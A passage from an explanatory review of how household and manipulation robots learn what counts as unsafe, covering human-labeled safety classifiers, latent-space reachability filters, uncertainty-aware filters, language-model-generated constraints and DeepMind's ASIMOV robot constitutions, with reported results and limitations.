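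The program searches for sequences worth labeling. It looks for those on which several copies of the classifier disagree and those unlike anything the user has labeled so far. It also looks for sequences with the highest predicted reward, to expose bad behavior that the classifier mistakes for good, and those with the lowest, to add examples of danger.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that received labels only for things they had done rarely came near the trap in training, and failed 75% of the time in the test. However, the "users" were programs that applied a known rule, and the first recordings came from random movements, which could break things in a real kitchen.

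Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced both the simulated users and the random movements with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The program then showed imagined clips to a contractor, who spent another 10 hours rating each moment by drawing a curve from −1 to 1. This training caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training an ordinary learner, which fell off the edge more than 900 times even in the best case. All the remaining events in training were the contractors' mistakes. The finished agent collected two of the arena's three apples on average, while the ordinary learner collected all three.

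Only one contractor rated the clips in each round, so the experiment doesn't show whether people agree on the ratings. People have little reason to disagree about the danger of a cliff edge, but in a home, one person may mind a wet glass on a wooden table while another doesn't.

Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers have no early stage for a person to label. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until its gripper opens. They suggest that what a robot learns with plastic cups might carry over to porcelain ones. People must also be able to recognize the danger, and someone watching a video can't see that a pan is hot.

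### What people avoid

Robots can also learn from people's judgment by watching what they do. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes earlier methods that infer constraints from expert demonstrations. These methods assume that the expert does the task as well as the constraints allow, so if the expert doesn't take a faster route, the methods infer that something on it is forbidden. For example, if a person always carries a cup around the laptop rather than over it, the learner concludes that the space above the laptop is off limits.

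This method needs no labels from people, but the assumption is strong. Early versions also had to be given the expert's exact goal. Later versions don't, but the expert's route still has to be at least locally the best one. If a person walks around the laptop to pick up a spoon, the robot would learn a constraint that doesn't exist. If all the demonstrations use full cups, the robot has no evidence that it may carry an empty cup over the laptop.

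### A failure label instead of a written set

Nakamura and colleagues needed only images labeled by whether a failure was visible. They trained a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how z changes after each action. They then used the labels to train a classifier ℓ(z) that gives a negative number for failures and a positive number otherwise. It replaces the unsafe set that a drone's designer writes by hand.

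The rest is the reachability calculation used for drones, carried out inside the learned model:

V(z) = min[ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) ]

where z′ is the predicted result of action a. As with the drones, a negative V means that nothing can prevent a failure any more, and the filter takes over when V gets close to zero.

In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, a red block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. With a safety critic trained by the same rule as the one on the USB arm, blocks fell in 28% of trials at one risk threshold. A stricter threshold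 lowered this only to 22% and left the task unfinished in 70% of trials.

They then tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the filter on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled candy. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those 4 runs, it lost a single Skittle. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. Still, the filter clearly made large spills rarer, and it didn't interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag properly.

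The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colors and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the network recognized the new bags as similar objects but wrongly predicted how they would move. This kind of error is awkward for a household robot because the new object looks familiar.

The method also needs examples of the failures it is supposed to prevent. Spilling candy 150 times does little harm, but recording a robot spilling boiling water near a child 150 times would be too dangerous.

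### Treating ignorance as a failure

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose model was trained on no examples of it entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that if the car entered, it would jump to a safe place, so a filter based on this model would let the car drive in.

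Their solution is to count unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next z, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty u. The filter then replaces ℓ(z) with

min[ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) ]

where ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a situation that the classifier rates as safe at 0.8 but that has an uncertainty of 0.9 gets a score of −0.4. The filter avoids it just as it would avoid a spill.

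They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure labels only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Labels and model ignorance | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Labels and all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last version also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. It fails slightly less often but finishes far fewer tasks. The third version is the better compromise, though it still fails in one trial out of five. The researchers also used their filter on a real arm playing Jenga, where it prevented more collapses than the older filter, but they don't claim that their filter can rule out failures.

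The filter's performance depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a driving simulation whose training data contained no failures, the filter detected 95% of the unsafe states with a calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher. Calibration provides a statistical guarantee on how often the filter flags familiar situations by mistake, but not on how many unfamiliar dangers it misses, because nobody has examples of those to calibrate with.

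*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the cameras then record and becomes more cautious when the errors grow. That should help with a stiff candy bag, provided the first few errors don't cause a spill.

Neither approach can restore information that the network has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same z, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. If the world model doesn't encode the water level in a cup, the filter can't distinguish a full cup from an empty one, so it will either block both from passing over the laptop or allow both.

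### Asking a language model for the rules

A language model is trained on a lot of text about water and laptops, so it can supply a safety rule about them without data from actual spills. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used one to write constraints for a real robot arm. The program first builds a labeled 3D map of the scene from camera images. For each object in the scene, it then prompts the language model GPT-4o to determine whether the held object may go above it, under it, around it and so on. It also queries the model on whether the arm should be extra careful near the object in the scene and whether it may rotate the held object.

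The program turns the answers into geometric constraints. If a cup of water must not go above the laptop, the program extends the laptop's shape up to the top of the workspace and forbids the gripper to enter that volume. A control barrier function, like the ones on drones, slows the arm as it approaches the boundary. If the answer was "caution", the arm may approach only a quarter as fast in the researchers' example.

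People steered the arm by remote control through several scenes. The table shows the average share of time steps that broke a constraint.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Collision and language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

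The zeros in the last column show that the arm stayed within the constraints, but the program counted only violations of constraints it had generated itself. If the language model had omitted a hazard, the count would still have been zero.

The researchers separately checked the rules against more than 50 constraints they considered correct. The language model found 99% of them when the program asked about one relationship at a time, and 78% when it asked for the whole list at once. But only 60% of the rules the model proposed when asked about one relationship at a time were correct, so many of its prohibitions were unnecessary. For a safety filter, unnecessary prohibitions are better than missing ones. The 99% may be too optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on this dataset.

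### Who decides what is undesirable

Google DeepMind built a much larger test called ASIMOV, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an image generator to add hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table, to ordinary pictures of homes and offices. They also turned US hospital injury reports into written scenarios. In each case, a model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, and for many of the questions, people decided the correct answer by vote.

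Voting produces one label per question but doesn't record how close the vote was. A model that matches the majority label gets the same score whether 51% or 100% of the voters chose it. Even when the voters all agree, a particular family may still want something different.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested "robot constitutions", lists of rules in plain language that go into the model's prompt. They generated many of these automatically from the hazardous pictures. They then used a program to find situations in which a rule gives a bad result and to amend the rule. For example, a strict ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule is to minimize harm.

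Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the one that did best overall. Part of this gain may come from the wording, because the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable in the first case and whether it violated the constitution in the second. The constitution made a bigger difference when they told the model to swap good and bad. Agreement then fell to 33.6% without a constitution but only to 80.9% with it. The often-quoted top score of 84.3% is the average of the normal and swapped results.

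That constitution is about 300,000 characters long, which slows the model down and is more than most owners would read. A constitution of 12,545 characters averaged 82.3% and seems a better choice for a robot that has to react quickly.

The researchers also tested a constitution on live video. The model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand. But it also rejected cutting a banana, because a rule protected fragile items, and cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. Rejecting the banana was a mistake, but the researchers treat the egg as a moral question on which people differ, and want users to edit the rules to fit their own values. Editable rules help here because a user can't easily correct a neural network that has learned the same mistake from images.

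### From the right answer to the right movement

A model may correctly answer that a cup of water should not go over a laptop and still move the cup there. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, note that robot policies that take instructions in words can fail to follow safety instructions unlike those in their training data. They therefore trained a separate filter that takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" along with the camera images and blocks movements that would violate the instruction.

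In a simulated task, the filter reduced the share of trials in which the robot hit a forbidden object from 76% to 46%, but it also reduced task completion from 100% to 40%. To check whether the filter followed the sentence or just avoided everything, the researchers steered the robot towards objects. It touched a forbidden object in 26% of trials and a permitted one in 74%, so the sentence clearly affected what the filter avoided. For objects that the filter had not seen in training, such as a moka pot, the rates were 52% and 60%, so naming one in the sentence protected it only slightly.

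Nakamura and colleagues had suggested that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could take over labeling failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The model with the highest overall accuracy, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the failures and correctly labeled 95.2% of the safe images as safe. Two models labeled every image as safe. Another caught 85.6% of the failures but raised a false alarm on 64% of the safe images. Some failures are hard to spot in a single image, such as a box the robot nudged out of place, and newer models may do better. On these results, though, a person still has to check the labels.

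Google DeepMind's second benchmark, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), tests whether models can judge the risk of injury in video and respect the limits of a particular robot's body. Smaller models that are fast enough to run on the robot itself generally scored lower than large ones. According to *ARC* (2026), models also did better with text than with video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot. *ARC* also reports that Google added a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026.

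Response time matters because the room changes while the model is computing. A child walking at 1 m/s moves two meters while the robot waits two seconds for an answer. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulated city that keeps moving while the model works. Eight vision-language models completed most of their tasks, but in the hardest setting only 0.7% of episodes ended without a safety event. The rate would probably be different in a home, because city traffic is more dangerous than most kitchens.

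Even a timely, correct decision can go wrong in execution. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) points out that a reasonable instruction can conflict with the physics of the situation. For example, a robot told to carry a cup of water around a laptop will spill the water if it turns too fast.

### What if the learned definition is wrong?

A learned definition of an undesired event can be wrong without anyone noticing. An engineer can read a rule such as "stay 10 cm from every obstacle" and see what it leaves out, but can't read a classifier that way, so a gap may first show up when the robot spills something. Sermanet and colleagues concede that no constitution is perfect either, because nobody can foresee every situation.

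One response is to make the robot cautious whenever the model is uncertain, as Seo and colleagues did. This helps with unfamiliar situations, and their experiment shows that it prevents failures. It doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be inaccurate even in situations the filter considers familiar.

Designers can also keep fixed physical limits underneath the learned rules. Brunke and colleagues' filter always enforces limits on collisions and on joint angles and speeds, whatever the language model outputs. A designer could add the contact-force limits that apply to industrial arms. A robot with such limits would be much less likely to injure someone, even if it misjudged every object in the room. But limits on force and speed won't keep water away from a laptop. Brunke and colleagues' rule against tilting the cup is only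 a penalty, because a strict limit could leave the arm with no permitted movement.

The two replies work best together if the learned rules can add prohibitions but never relax the fixed limits. A false alarm then usually does no more than leave a task unfinished, such as cutting a banana, and a missed hazard leaves the robot no more dangerous than it would be without the learned rules. However, when the filter on the Skittles arm takes over, it makes its own learned movements, so a false alarm can cause a movement nobody asked for. Brunke and colleagues' filter instead searches for the permitted movement closest to the one the person or policy commanded, so its movements are easier to anticipate.

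A household robot can often stop and ask a person for help, which is much harder for a car in traffic. One of the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated includes an instruction to seek guidance in unfamiliar situations. For example, if the robot can't see whether a cup is full, it can ask the owner.
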